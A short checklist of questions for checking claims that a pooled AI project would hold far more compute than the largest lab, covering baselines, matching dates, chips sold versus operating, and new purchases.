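- What is the baseline? It could be the largest lab's fleet, the largest run that lab could make in an emergency, or the record run so far. If the project puts all its chips into one run, compare it with a lab that does the same.
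- Do both figures refer to the same date? At fourfold annual growth, a gap of 20 months produces a factor of ten without any merger.
- Does the claim count chips sold or chips operating? Use the same measure for the pool and the lab, and subtract any chips that the project could not integrate.
- Does the total include new purchases? If so, find out whether the companies would have bought those chips anyway, and give the lab its share of them in the comparison.
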